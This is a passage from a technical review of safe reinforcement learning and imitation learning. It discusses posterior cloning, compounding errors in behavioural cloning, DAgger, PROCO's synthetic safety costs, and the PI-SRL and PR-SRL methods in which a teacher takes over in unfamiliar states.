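| Libero, 16 tasks | Before reinforcement learning | 22.2 | 20.9 | 23.5 |
| | After 1,000 trial runs | 33.1 | 43.1 | 55.1 |
| | After 2,000 trial runs | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Robomimic Lift | Before | 71.0 | 68.0 | 69.7 |
| | After 2,000 | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Robomimic Can | Before | 43.1 | 42.3 | 44.7 |
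| | After 2,000 | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| Robomimic Square | Before | 17.9 | 17.8 | 18.1 |
| | After 2,000 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

The policies performed about equally well before reinforcement learning but very differently afterwards on Libero. On Lift, 2,000 trial runs did not improve the ordinary clone. On Square, the difference is within the margin of error for this fine-tuning method, but posterior cloning had a clear advantage with two others. With one of those, which adjusts the policy's own weights, posterior cloning reached a 75 per cent success rate with about half as many samples.

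Wagenmaker and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on ten human demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 trial runs, the ordinary clone's successes rose from 3 in 20 to 5 in 20, and the posterior version's rose from 7 to 13. When they replaced the corn with a banana, the ordinary clone's successes rose from 2 to 10 and the posterior version's from 4 to 16. Twenty test runs per condition is a small sample, but the results point in the same direction as the simulations.

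A further test on Lift complicates the explanation. It used one policy to collect the trial runs and another to propose actions afterwards. When the ordinary clone collected the data and the posterior version proposed the actions, the success rate was 82.7 per cent, slightly above the 81.3 per cent when the posterior version did both. With the roles reversed, it was 29.4 per cent. So the benefit came from giving the critic a wider choice of actions, not from exploring more widely during data collection. This is one task and one fine-tuning method, but it suggests that the clone's runs contained enough information and that the clone seldom proposed the better actions.

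Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether language models have the same limit, or whether reinforcement learning takes them beyond what the pretrained model already samples. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) summarizes the opening positions. Yue and colleagues found that pretrained models close much of the gap to trained ones when each gets many attempts at a problem, while Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training solves problems the pretrained model fails even then. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a clear reason to expect a limit, because training has nothing to reinforce on a problem for which the model never samples a correct solution. Recent evidence from released models also supports a limit. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from, and newly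 solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5 per cent held up on closer checking. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also concludes that such training changes a model's final outputs and not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The best recent evidence against a limit comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, in which Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a small language model to simplify logic circuits one step at a time and then set problems too long to solve that way. The model rarely solved these even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four rising levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each problem, by combining several steps into one. The two sides are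 closer than they sound, because in a related experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues such combinations did not reliably appear unless pretraining had included chains of the individual steps. Reinforcement learning can apparently combine skills that the starting model has, but there is much less evidence that it can supply missing ones.

### The price of exploring more

Exploring more would let the agent reach the states its starting knowledge leaves out far more often. If the delivery robot acted entirely at random for the five steps of the short cut, it would get through once in 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts instead of once in 100 million.

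But if one in a hundred of the other 1,023 action sequences ends in a stairwell, the robot will fall down the stairs about ten times, on average, before it first finds the short cut. A systematic search that never repeats a sequence would halve this to about five. Better algorithms can reduce the number further by learning from each attempt, but the robot still faces the "Heaven or Hell" choice that Plaut and colleagues describe.

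An operator may therefore reasonably leave the gap alone and accept the loss of 5 units of reward per run.

### When nobody demonstrated the recovery

A state missing from the starting knowledge is a safety problem in itself when the agent can end up there without choosing to and the wrong response there leads to an error state. A helicopter can't avoid gusts of wind, for example, whereas a robot can stay away from a short cut it doesn't know.

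Suppose a gust tips a helicopter steeply in one flight out of 1,000, and recovering takes three correct actions in a row. The teacher knows how to recover, but if the demonstrations consist of 200 ordinary flights, there is an 82 per cent chance that none includes such a gust. In that case, a tabular clone would choose at random among, say, four actions at each step, and would recover from one gust in 64. A neural network would behave less predictably, but its training data would give no more reason to expect the correct actions.

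Here the wind eventually brings about the missing state, so the agent does get data about it and avoids the loop that kept the delivery robot ignorant. But it loses a helicopter with each lesson. If it kept choosing actions at random, it would crash an average of 63 times before its first recovery.

This gap barely affects measures based on average reward. If a normal flight earns a reward of 5 and a crash brings a penalty of 100, the missing recovery lowers the average return by about 0.1 per flight. The missing short cut lowered the delivery robot's return by fifty times as much and harmed nobody. An algorithm guaranteed to find a policy within Δ = 0.1 of the best possible return could still produce one that crashes the helicopter in almost every gust. C\* can also be misleading. If the teacher flies perfectly, C\* is 1, because it describes the policy that produced the data, not the 200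 recorded flights.

Recording more ordinary flights would be slow, because it would take about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one gust. The teacher can save time by deliberately tipping the helicopter at a safe height and recording the recovery.

Posterior cloning is no substitute for this, and it has a small drawback of its own. Suppose the data contain exactly one recovery, and the teacher flew it correctly. An ordinary tabular clone would repeat it every time, but the posterior formula gives each correct action a probability of only 40 per cent. For a task of 100 steps, the theory prescribes mixing the posterior policy into the clone at a weight of 1 per cent, which leads to at least one wrong action in about 2 per cent of gusts. Extra variety in states with little data is worthwhile for a robot arm, where a failed grasp does little harm, but in a helicopter a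 single wrong action in those states may be fatal.

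## When exploration leads to states the agent knows nothing about

A gust of wind or the agent's own exploration can carry a helicopter into a state that its teacher never demonstrated. This is the second weakness that García and Fernández name, but they don't describe the steps between the first unfamiliar state and the damage. It helps to separate these steps because the danger depends on how often each one leads to the next.

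### From a small deviation to a crash

Suppose a car's initial policy comes from recordings of a careful driver who always kept to the middle of the lane. One steering action differs slightly from what the driver would have done, and the car ends up half a metre right of the middle. No recording shows the car in that position, so the policy's next action is a guess. This is distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the states the agent meets. A network trained on the recordings will probably hold the wheel straight, because the driver nearly always did. If the car is pointing slightly towards the verge, this takes it further from the middle, and the recordings become even less help. A few seconds later a wheel hits the verge at full speed, although no single action was far from what the driver did.

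Most deviations end harmlessly. On a wide, empty road the car can drift without hitting anything, and even a policy that steers only weakly back towards the middle will correct the drift. Damage occurs only when a deviation grows and an error state is close enough for the agent to reach before anything corrects the deviation.

The first deviation can come from exploration, imperfect copying of the teacher or noise in the environment. Engineers directly control only exploration, through ε or σ. Noise remains even if the copy is perfect and the agent never explores. An exercise in *Q-learning*, a section of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, has a wind that moves the agent one cell further up than expected a third of the time and one cell further down another third. Beside a cliff, such a wind would blow even a perfect agent off the edge on its first step a third of the time.

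Copying errors are usually much rarer than exploratory actions. An epsilon-greedy agent with four actions and ε = 0.1 departs from its policy on 7.5 per cent of steps, while a good clone might disagree with its teacher on 0.1 per cent. But copying errors are systematic, so they can accumulate. Suppose a car shifts sideways by 1 centimetre for every metre it drives, and nothing corrects the shift. If the direction is random each time, the shifts partly cancel, and the car is typically about 10 centimetres off after 100 metres. If a flaw in the cloned policy always shifts the car to the right, it is 1 metre off after the same distance.

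### A perfect route along a cliff

A well-known example from Sutton and Barto shows the effect of exploration alone. An agent crosses a grid from start to goal, and the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. After some training, Q-learning has the right values for the route along the edge, but with ε = 0.1 the agent still sometimes falls because it picks a random action 10% of the time.

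Suppose designers give an agent this knowledge before it begins. At each step beside the cliff, one of the four actions is fatal, so the agent takes it with probability 0.1 / 4 = 0.025. If the route has ten such steps, and one ignores the detours that harmless random moves cause, the chance of a fall in one episode is

$$1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 0.22.$$

An agent that only followed the initial policy would never fall, but an agent that also explores has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 20 episodes unharmed.

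Better starting knowledge wouldn't help here, because the agent already knows that the cliff is there, and epsilon-greedy exploration picks some actions at random regardless of what the agent knows. Sarsa, a learning rule closely related to Q-learning, does help because it updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next, even when that action is random. Cells near the edge therefore get lower values, and the agent learns a longer route further from the cliff. It earns more reward during training than the Q-learning agent, whose route would be better only if it stopped exploring. So a route demonstrated by a teacher who makes no mistakes can still be a bad starting point for an agent that explores.

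Moving the route back by one cell, so that a narrow ledge separates it from the drop, shows how ignorance adds to the risk. Each step along the route has a 2.5 per cent chance of putting the agent on the ledge. If the agent knows to step straight back, it falls only when another random action sends it over the edge, in about one visit in 38. If its teacher never stood on the ledge, all four actions there may have the same starting value, and the agent chooses among them at random. It is then as likely to fall as to return, so half of its visits end in a fall. Over ten steps, the informed agent falls in about 0.7 per cent of episodes and the uninformed one in about 12 per cent, although both follow the same route and explore equally often. If the uninformed agent stores its values in a table, falling from one cell of the ledge also teaches it nothing about the next.

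### How copying errors grow

A cloned policy makes copying errors even when engineers switch exploration off. Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will face the same kind of inputs it trained on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this assumption fails for a cloned policy because its actions determine which states it reaches next.

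Let *p* be the probability that the clone disagrees with the teacher, measured in the states the teacher visits, and let each of the *T* steps of a task cost between 0 and 1. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\text{clone}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2 p.$$

One factor of *T* appears because the clone has *T* chances to make its first error. The other appears because that error may put it in states the teacher never visited, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. With *p* = 0.001, a clone that always recovered at once would make an average of 0.1 errors in 100 steps. A clone that went wrong at every step after its first error would average about 5 errors in 100 steps and about 19 in 200, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the errors.

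This is a worst case, but real examples come close to it. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to copy how a human player steers a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The track floats in space, and the kart can fall off at any point. When it does, the game puts it back in the middle of the track. Training on more of the human's laps did not reduce the program's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

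The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game. The clone often left Mario pressed against an obstacle. The teacher always jumped from a distance, so the data contained no example of getting over an obstacle from right beside it.

### Asking the teacher about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then controls the agent, and the teacher labels every state the agent reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the old data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats. The teacher can also take some of the actions in the early rounds, when the policy performs worst.

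On the kart track, each round of DAgger used one lap, or about 1,000 data points. The kart almost never fell after five rounds, and never after fifteen. An earlier iterative method, SMILe, still had about two falls per lap after twenty rounds. In the Mario game, DAgger's policy eventually learned to get unstuck, because it had been stuck often enough for the teacher to label those states.

The theory explains when this works. Let *u* be the largest extra cost of a single wrong action if the teacher took over immediately afterwards, and let *q* be the error rate that the best available policy achieves on the states collected during training. After enough rounds, some policy that DAgger has produced satisfies approximately

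$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + u\,T\,q,$$

plus a constant that does not grow with *T*. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the cost grows only linearly with the length of the task. If a wrong action is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the growth is quadratic again. The guarantee is therefore weakest in exactly the settings where damage is permanent, because no teacher can steer a car back up a cliff.

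DAgger also requires the learner to make mistakes before the teacher can label them. In a game, a fall loses the player a second or two. With a real helicopter, the early rounds would need a teacher ready to take back the controls, and a prudent teacher would never let the learner reach the states just before a crash.

### Milder growth, and much worse growth

Later theory has made the outlook for imitation better in some cases and worse in others. For discrete actions, such as moves in a board game, Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that a longer task need not make imitation any worse, provided that training uses the logarithmic loss given earlier for behavioural cloning. This is possible because if the clone's whole run matches the teacher's 99 times out of 100, only the remaining run can go wrong, however long the task is.

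Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, explain why this reassurance doesn't carry over to most robots. A clone can copy its teacher's chess move exactly but can only approximate a steering angle, so it is slightly wrong at every step. These small errors can either die out or compound.

A clone's errors can provably compound even in systems where the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the teacher does. For some of these systems, every smooth, deterministic clone makes larger errors when it runs than on the teacher's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If errors grew by 10 per cent per step, a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre would become about 1.4 metres after 100 steps. The result also holds for offline reinforcement learning, because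 it depends on the kind of policy and not on how the algorithm finds it.

The proof sets up two possible worlds, each with its own physics and teacher. Each teacher's behaviour is stable in its own world and unstable in the other, and the learner has too few demonstrations to determine which world it is in. Doing nothing would be stable in both worlds, but it would not copy the teacher. Any policy that copies the teacher well risks destabilizing one of the worlds.

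The result is stronger if the system itself may be unstable, like a hovering helicopter that tips over unless someone corrects it. In the worst case, error then grows exponentially for any algorithm and any kind of policy that learns from the teacher's runs alone. But if those runs are spread widely enough around the usual route, plain cloning works well.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) turn these exceptions into two practical methods. For systems that settle down by themselves, they prove that it is enough for the policy to choose a sequence of actions and carry it out without looking at the state in between. This interrupts the loop in which each error distorts the next observation and so the next action. Many robot arms qualify, because a fast low-level controller already holds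 the arm near its commanded position, but the robot can't react to surprises mid-sequence.

Less forgiving systems need different demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the teacher's actions during some demonstrations, which pushes the system slightly off course, so the recording also includes the teacher's corrections. With enough noise, this method worked about as well in a simulated running task as DAgger and other methods that return to the teacher repeatedly. It was more reliable than those methods in a simulated humanoid task, partly because their early policies performed so badly that the states they reached were of little use.

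This trade-off is attractive in a risky setting because the teacher is in control when the deviations occur. But the proof assumes that the teacher can recover from small disturbances, and the noise only leads to states close to the teacher's route. An agent that later explores further will again reach states it knows nothing about.

### Safe demonstrations contain no failures

Even if the agent can return to familiar states, it needs to recognize danger in unfamiliar ones. Many safe reinforcement learning algorithms learn to do this from a cost, which is usually 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. In a set of safe demonstrations, every cost is 0, so a network can fit the data perfectly by predicting 0 for every state and action, including driving into a wall.

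Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* how good safety practice can make this worse. When a robot is about to hit an obstacle, its operators stop the run. The last recorded state satisfies every constraint, so it is labelled safe in the data, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle if nobody had intervened. Xue and colleagues call such states safe but infeasible.

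The PROCO method replaces the missing failures with artificial ones. A language model takes a written description of the safety rule and writes a short program that marks states as safe or unsafe. Its instructions are to be conservative and mark near misses as unsafe too. PROCO then checks the program against up to 100 real unsafe samples and against the safe data. The program should catch all the unsafe samples and reject between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe data. If it fails either check, the language model gets the result and tries again.

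In one task, a robot had to stay at least 30 centimetres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The first program rejected 2 per cent of the safe data. The second widened the margins to 60 centimetres for hazards and 75 for pillars, and rejected 40 per cent. The third used margins of 45 centimetres for hazards and 60 for pillars.

PROCO next trains several networks on the safe data to predict the state that follows each action. It uses these networks as a simulator, starting from recorded states and running the current policy for a few steps with added noise. It keeps the simulated runs that include a violation. From these and the original data it estimates, for each state,

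$$V^{*}(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t} h(s_t),$$

where *h* is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere. The maximum picks out the worst moment of a run, and the minimum picks the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If the result is positive, even the best policy starting from *s* ends up in an unsafe state. An existing offline algorithm then uses these estimates to train a policy that stays away from such states.

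Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks, 12 in navigation and 5 with speed limits, after deleting all unsafe samples from the training data. They added it to LSPC, CAPS and FISOR, three offline algorithms designed for safety. They counted an agent as safe if its cost was 10 or less, so it could still spend about ten steps of an episode in unsafe states.

| Method | Safe tasks, out of 17 | Average cost | Average reward |
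|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0 | 4.44 | 0.36 |
| LSPC | 2 | 6.99 | 0.38 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 | 1.44 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 4.96 | 0.38 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

The first row may be the most important, because the cloned policies were unsafe on every task even though their training data contained no violations. FISOR, which also optimizes for reward, had more than twice the cost of cloning. Without examples of danger, optimizing for reward took it further from the data and into unsafe states. However, deleting the violations left many of the steps leading up to them in the data, so a policy cloned from a consistently careful teacher might do better.

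PROCO reduced the cost greatly, but it also reduced the reward, from 0.50 to 0.14 for FISOR. Some of the agents may be safe partly because they do very little. But on a speed-limit task with a four-legged robot, FISOR with PROCO had no violations and still earned a reward of 0.52.

The artificial failures depend on the simulator and on the written rule, which covers only the hazards that somebody thought to describe. The simulator has learned only from safe data, so its predictions become guesses where the danger begins. The conservative margins help by moving the boundary closer to the recorded states, so a simulated run reaches it in fewer steps. In the navigation tasks, where the physics was harder to predict, longer simulated runs made the agents less safe. The agents were also less safe when Xue and colleagues skipped the checks on the language model's program, so the method does benefit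 from a few real failures.

### Riskier than what?

The cliff example shows how large the increase García and Fernández describe can be. The initial policy never falls when run unchanged, but with 10 per cent random actions it falls in about 22 per cent of episodes. That is still far safer than starting with no prior knowledge. An agent that chose every action at random would take the fatal one a quarter of the time, so over ten steps beside the edge it would fall in 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent, of episodes.

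In some states, an agent that starts out acting randomly can do better than one that starts from prior knowledge. A random player would eventually have jumped over the obstacle where the cloned Mario got stuck repeating the same useless action. Simchowitz and colleagues built a system to be hard to imitate, an extreme case designed to prove a theorem. In that system, random actions at first caused larger errors than the learned policies did, but those errors didn't accumulate, and by the end random actions had done better than every learned policy, including the more sophisticated ones.

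A competent agent can also reach more dangerous places. A car that steers and accelerates at random will probably hit something in the car park at walking pace, but a car first trained on good demonstrations may reach its first unfamiliar state on a motorway at 120 km/h, where a wrong action does far more harm.

The number of runs matters as much as the risk of each one, because people may let an agent that looks competent practise where they would never allow a random one. If the agent on the cliff route looks safe enough to run for 1,000 episodes, a 22 per cent risk of falling per episode means about 220 falls, while a random agent that is never allowed to run has none. This argument is based on how people are likely to behave, not on a measured effect, but it assumes only ordinary confidence in a machine that has worked well so far.

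That confidence may rest on the wrong test. If engineers watch the initial policy complete 50 runs without failing while exploration is switched off, they can be 95 per cent sure that it fails in fewer than about 6 per cent of such runs. But they learn almost nothing about how often it will fail once it begins to explore, since even the agent on the cliff would pass this test every time.

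## Experiments that cloned a safe controller and then improved it

In a study that first appeared in 2012, García and Fernández had already measured what happens when a policy that never fails begins to explore. They cloned existing controllers that had no accidents but were far from optimal, checked that the clones had no accidents either, and then counted accidents as they raised the exploration noise σ. They tried their method, Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL), on four simulated tasks: parking a car, balancing a pole on a moving cart, hovering a helicopter and managing a company.

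### Known and unknown states

A PI-SRL agent stores its knowledge as a list of cases, called the case base. Each case holds a state *s*, an action *a* and an estimate *V*(*s*) of the return from that state. A state is itself a list of numbers, such as the car's position and angle, so the agent can compute the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between any two states. Let *d*(*s*) be the distance from *s* to the nearest state in the case base. The state is known if this distance is at most a threshold θ, and unknown otherwise. The risk function is a step:

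$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d(s) \le \theta \\ 1 & \text{if } d(s) > \theta \end{cases}$$

García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states when the teacher was in control. A state therefore counts as unknown when it is further from every stored case than the system moves in an average step.

PI-SRL defines risk by whether a state is unfamiliar, not whether it is dangerous. An empty field that nobody has driven across has a risk of 1, while a stored position one centimetre from a wall has a risk of 0. PI-SRL can calculate this risk before anything has gone wrong, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki defined risk in 2005 as the probability of ending in an error state, which their agent could estimate only by having accidents.

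### Cloning the teacher

PI-SRL begins with an empty case base. At each step, the agent finds the nearest case. In a known state, it takes the action stored in that case. In an unknown state, the teacher acts, and the agent stores the state and the teacher's action as a new case. If the case base grows beyond a set size, the agent deletes the cases it has used least. In the parking and pole tasks, the teacher chose every action at first and almost none after 40 to 50 trials, and there were no accidents during this period.

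It would be simpler to record everything the teacher does and always copy the nearest record. García and Fernández tried this informally with the helicopter. They recorded 100 flights, which gave 600,000 cases, and the resulting policy still crashed constantly. The selective clone flew safely with fewer than 50,000. In the formal comparisons, the plain copy stored every case from 15 helicopter flights, 50 parking trials or 25 runs of the company:

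| Task | Steps per episode | Teacher's average reward | Selective clone | Plain copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | a few dozen | 4.75 | almost identical | similar |
| Pole balancing | up to 10,000 | 9,292 | 9,230 | 8,055, with most runs failing |
| Helicopter | up to 6,000 | −78,036 | −85,130 | far worse, with constant crashes |
| Company | up to 52 | €5.24 million | €4.02 million | €3.98 million |

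García and Fernández blame the crashes on compounding error. The nearest record never matches the current state exactly, so its action is slightly wrong. Once the helicopter is far from every record, the chance of reaching an error state "greatly increases". The survey uses almost the same words about exploration, so these crashes are probably part of the evidence behind its warning.

Plain copying failed in the two tasks that last thousands of steps and worked in the two that last a few dozen. That fits the theory of compounding error, though the tasks differ in other ways.

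The selective clone probably did better because, like DAgger, it collected the teacher's actions in states that the learner's own errors had led to. But in PI-SRL the teacher also takes over as soon as the state is unfamiliar.

### Improving the clone

The agent next runs the clone repeatedly and averages the returns to estimate *V*(*s*) for each case. It then explores, following the same procedure in every episode:

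1. In a known state, take the nearest case's action plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. In an unknown state, let the teacher act until the agent is back in a known one.
3. At the end, compare the episode's total reward with the best so far. If it falls short by more than 5 per cent of the best, change nothing.
4. Otherwise, store the unknown states as new cases, with the teacher's actions and the returns that followed. For each known state, calculate

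$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

and, if δ is positive, replace the stored action with the noisy one and raise *V*(*s*).

The quantity δ is positive when the reward plus the discounted value of the next state exceeds the return the agent expected. Suppose the agent expects a return of 4, receives a reward of −0.1 and reaches a state worth 5. With γ = 0.9, δ is −0.1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.4, so the agent keeps the new action.

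Discarding poor episodes protects the clone from bad data, but the agent then learns almost nothing from a crash. An episode that ends in a crash normally scores too low to count, so the case base doesn't change. When the agent next reaches the same state, it adds noise of the same size to the same action and runs the same risk. It becomes safer only if the search for reward happens to lead it away from the danger.

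### What improvement cost

In the parking task, the teacher always took the long way round an obstacle. With σ = 0.0009, the agent had no collisions, but it parked little better than the teacher. With σ = 0.09, it earned the highest total reward, 3,053 over 500 trials (about 6.1 per trial, against the teacher's 4.75), but it also averaged 78.8 collisions, or nearly one trial in six. With σ = 0.9, the agent collided much more often and earned less reward.

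Snapshots of the case base from a run at σ = 0.09 show how the agent improved. By trial 50, it still passed the obstacle on the teacher's side but cut closer to it. By trial 100, it had found a shorter route on the other side. By trial 200, it had deleted the teacher's route. Exploration filled an important gap in the agent's starting knowledge, but it also caused the collisions. With too little noise to find the new route, the agent would have stayed safe but kept using a suboptimal route.

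Deleting the least-used cases may make the agent lose valuable experience that it rarely needs, as García and Fernández acknowledge. A helicopter's recovery from an unusual gust is one example. The loss does less harm while the teacher is available, because a state whose case was deleted becomes unknown again and the teacher takes over.

In pole balancing, the agent became safer as it improved. The reward is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is in the middle of its track, which is as far as possible from both kinds of failure (a tilt of more than 12 degrees, or a cart more than 2.4 metres from the centre). At σ = 0.00009, there were 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the next 8,000, so the failure rate fell by more than half. In the parking task, the reward instead encouraged the agent to drive closer to the obstacle.

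The helicopter also learned to stay near the middle of its safe region. With σ = 0.0009, it never crashed in 5,000 flights, and its penalty averaged about 36,000 per flight, compared with 85,000 for the clone. García and Fernández call this performance weak because σ = 0.009 cut the penalty to about 15,000 with what they describe as a low number of crashes. For a real helicopter, though, cutting the penalty by more than half without crashing would be a good result.

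The company had no bankruptcies at σ = 9. It earned the most at σ = 90, with a few bankruptcies, and at σ = 900 it earned less and went bankrupt more often. In both the helicopter and company tasks, the largest tested σ without failures and the σ with the most reward differed by only a factor of ten. The right σ also depends on the units of the actions, so it can't be carried over from one task to another.

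Searching for a good value of σ can cause accidents. García and Fernández recommend starting at σ = 0.0000009 and raising it until the policy is good or "the amount of damage or injury is high". This is harmless in a simulator. On a real machine, an operator seeking the best reward may damage something before learning that σ is too high.

### Comparison with other methods

García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with Geibel and Wysotzki's method and with the evolutionary method that won the 2009 helicopter competition. In the helicopter task, the evolutionary method received slightly more reward than PI-SRL but crashed far more often. All of its crashes happened early in learning, whereas PI-SRL's happened later. An agent that starts from a safe clone can therefore fly without an accident at first and then crash once it has explored further.

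Geibel and Wysotzki's agent started from the same safe cases as PI-SRL, but it relied on a learned estimate of risk instead of handing control to the teacher. In the helicopter task, it crashed more often and earned less than PI-SRL with σ = 0.009, at every setting García and Fernández tried. At the more cautious settings, crashes became much rarer only after about 3,000 episodes, when the agent had learned its risk function. In the company task, it never went bankrupt often enough to learn one. This is the study's closest comparison between safe starting knowledge alone and the same knowledge with a teacher that can take over, but the two algorithms also learn differently, so the teacher may not explain the whole difference.

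### Collisions with no deliberate exploration

The parking simulator always added noise to the steering, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to imitate imperfect machinery. In another test, García and Fernández took the clone that had learned under this noise, set σ to 0 and raised the steering noise to 0.3. The clone, which had not collided before, hit the wall continually. With still more noise, it collided in every episode.

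The agent reached unfamiliar states without exploring, because the steering had become noisier. The teacher was already taking over in every unknown state, but this did not prevent the collisions. García and Fernández do not report a run of the teacher alone with the noisier steering, so it is unclear how many collisions came from gaps in the clone's knowledge and how many would have happened to any driver of such a car.

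The reward rose slightly during this test because the noise sometimes took the car along better routes, and the agent stored the teacher's actions there. However, with σ = 0 the agent could not find better actions than the teacher's. The faulty steering exposed the car to much of the danger of exploration but gave the agent few of the benefits.

### Starting from worse policies

García and Fernández also varied the helicopter's starting policy while keeping σ at 0.009:

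| Starting policy | Average reward | Crashes at the start | Result of further learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | −13,940 | none | no loss, perhaps a slight gain |
| Safe clone | −85,130 | none | near-optimal |
| Poor | −91,724 | occasional | near-optimal, with more crashes on the way |
| Very poor | −108,548 | nearly every flight | some improvement, then stuck in a local optimum |

Only the very poor start ended in a local optimum, a policy that any small change makes worse even though a very different policy would be better. The agent can therefore tolerate some flaws in its starting knowledge if it is allowed to crash while it corrects them. With both flawed starts, the helicopter crashed most often at the beginning and less often as the agent learned to keep it away from the error states.

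The near-optimal policy kept its performance because of the 5 per cent rule. With a best score of −13,940, only an episode that scored above about −14,637 could change the policy, so failed experiments could not make it worse.

The safe clone and the poor policy differed by less than 8 per cent in average reward, but only the poor policy crashed, so average reward again did not reveal the danger.

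### When the teacher takes over too late

PI-SRL hands over control only after the agent has left the states it knows. By then a helicopter may be tilting too fast for any action to save it. In the survey, García and Fernández acknowledge that waiting until the distance exceeds θ "may be too late". They credit a 2013 paper by García and colleagues with a progressive risk function, which makes the agent call the teacher more often as it approaches the edge of the known states. The resulting algorithm is called PR-SRL (Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning).

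García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe and test it in full. The risk is now the probability that the teacher chooses the next action:

$$\varrho(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k - 1 - k\,d(s)/\theta}}$$

The parameter *k* sets how steep the curve is. With *k* = 6, the probability that the teacher acts is less than 1 per cent when the state exactly matches a stored one, 12 per cent at half the threshold distance, 73 per cent at the threshold and 98 per cent at one and a half times the threshold. As *k* grows, the curve approaches the old step function.

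The −1 in the exponent moves the curve towards the familiar states, so the teacher steps in earlier. (The equation printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make the teacher step in later, but the paper's description and results fit the version given here.) Without this shift, a smooth curve makes the agent more likely to explore on its own in a state it doesn't know. At *k* = 12, this happened on about 122 of the 6,000 steps in a helicopter flight without the shift, and on about 47 with it. However, the shift also made the teacher take over unnecessarily more often, on 739 steps in known states instead of 483.

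With the shift and *k* = 6, the helicopter agent earned about as much reward as it did under PI-SRL and never crashed in ten runs of 5,000 flights each. The company agent also matched its PI-SRL earnings and never went bankrupt in ten runs of 100 episodes. At *k* = 1 and *k* = 3, the agents also had no failures but earned less. At *k* = 12, failures returned in both tasks. These results are strong for the simulators used, but an operator still has to choose *k*. García and Fernández suggest raising it step by step and stopping once the policy is good enough.

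PR-SRL also drops the separate cloning phase. To check whether that phase mattered, García and Fernández ran PI-SRL on the helicopter task with and without it. Without it, the agent began with an empty case base and earned less at first, while the teacher did most of the flying, but it caught up and had a similar number of crashes. Filling the case base before exploration therefore did not make the agent safer in this experiment. The competent teacher that both versions could call on in unknown states seems to have mattered more.

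The teacher also remained necessary. Under PI-SRL, the helicopter was in an unknown state for an average of 667 of its 6,000 steps, so the teacher still flew about one step in nine. Without the teacher after training, the agent would have no stored action for those states.

The method therefore depends on how good the teacher is. García and Fernández tested PR-SRL with one teacher that crashed occasionally and another that crashed constantly, and crashes returned in both cases. The agent still learned a near-optimal policy with the first teacher, but its performance dropped sharply with the second. PR-SRL crashed less often than either teacher, and far less often than PI-SRL did with the same teachers.

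### Beyond the four simulators

All of these tests took place in simulators. Each learning curve in the 2012 study shows only two runs, though the accident totals are averages over ten runs. García and Shafie (2020) later used PR-SRL on a real NAO, a small humanoid robot, in *Teaching a humanoid robot to walk faster through Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The robot learned much faster and fell less often with PR-SRL than with the other algorithms they tried.

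Both methods assume that nearby states call for similar actions and that similar actions have similar effects. These assumptions can fail near an obstacle, where steering left may be safe for a car just to the left of a post but disastrous for one just to the right of it. PI-SRL coped with the obstacle in the parking task, but García and Fernández warn that its exploration would often lead to error states if the edge of the known region were also the edge of the dangerous one.

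The distance measure is another weak point. It adds differences in position, speed and rotation as if they were the same kind of quantity, so without rescaling, a difference of 0.2 metres counts as much as one of 0.2 metres per second. Distances between raw pixels would be nearly useless for camera images, because a small change in lighting can alter every pixel without affecting what the robot should do.

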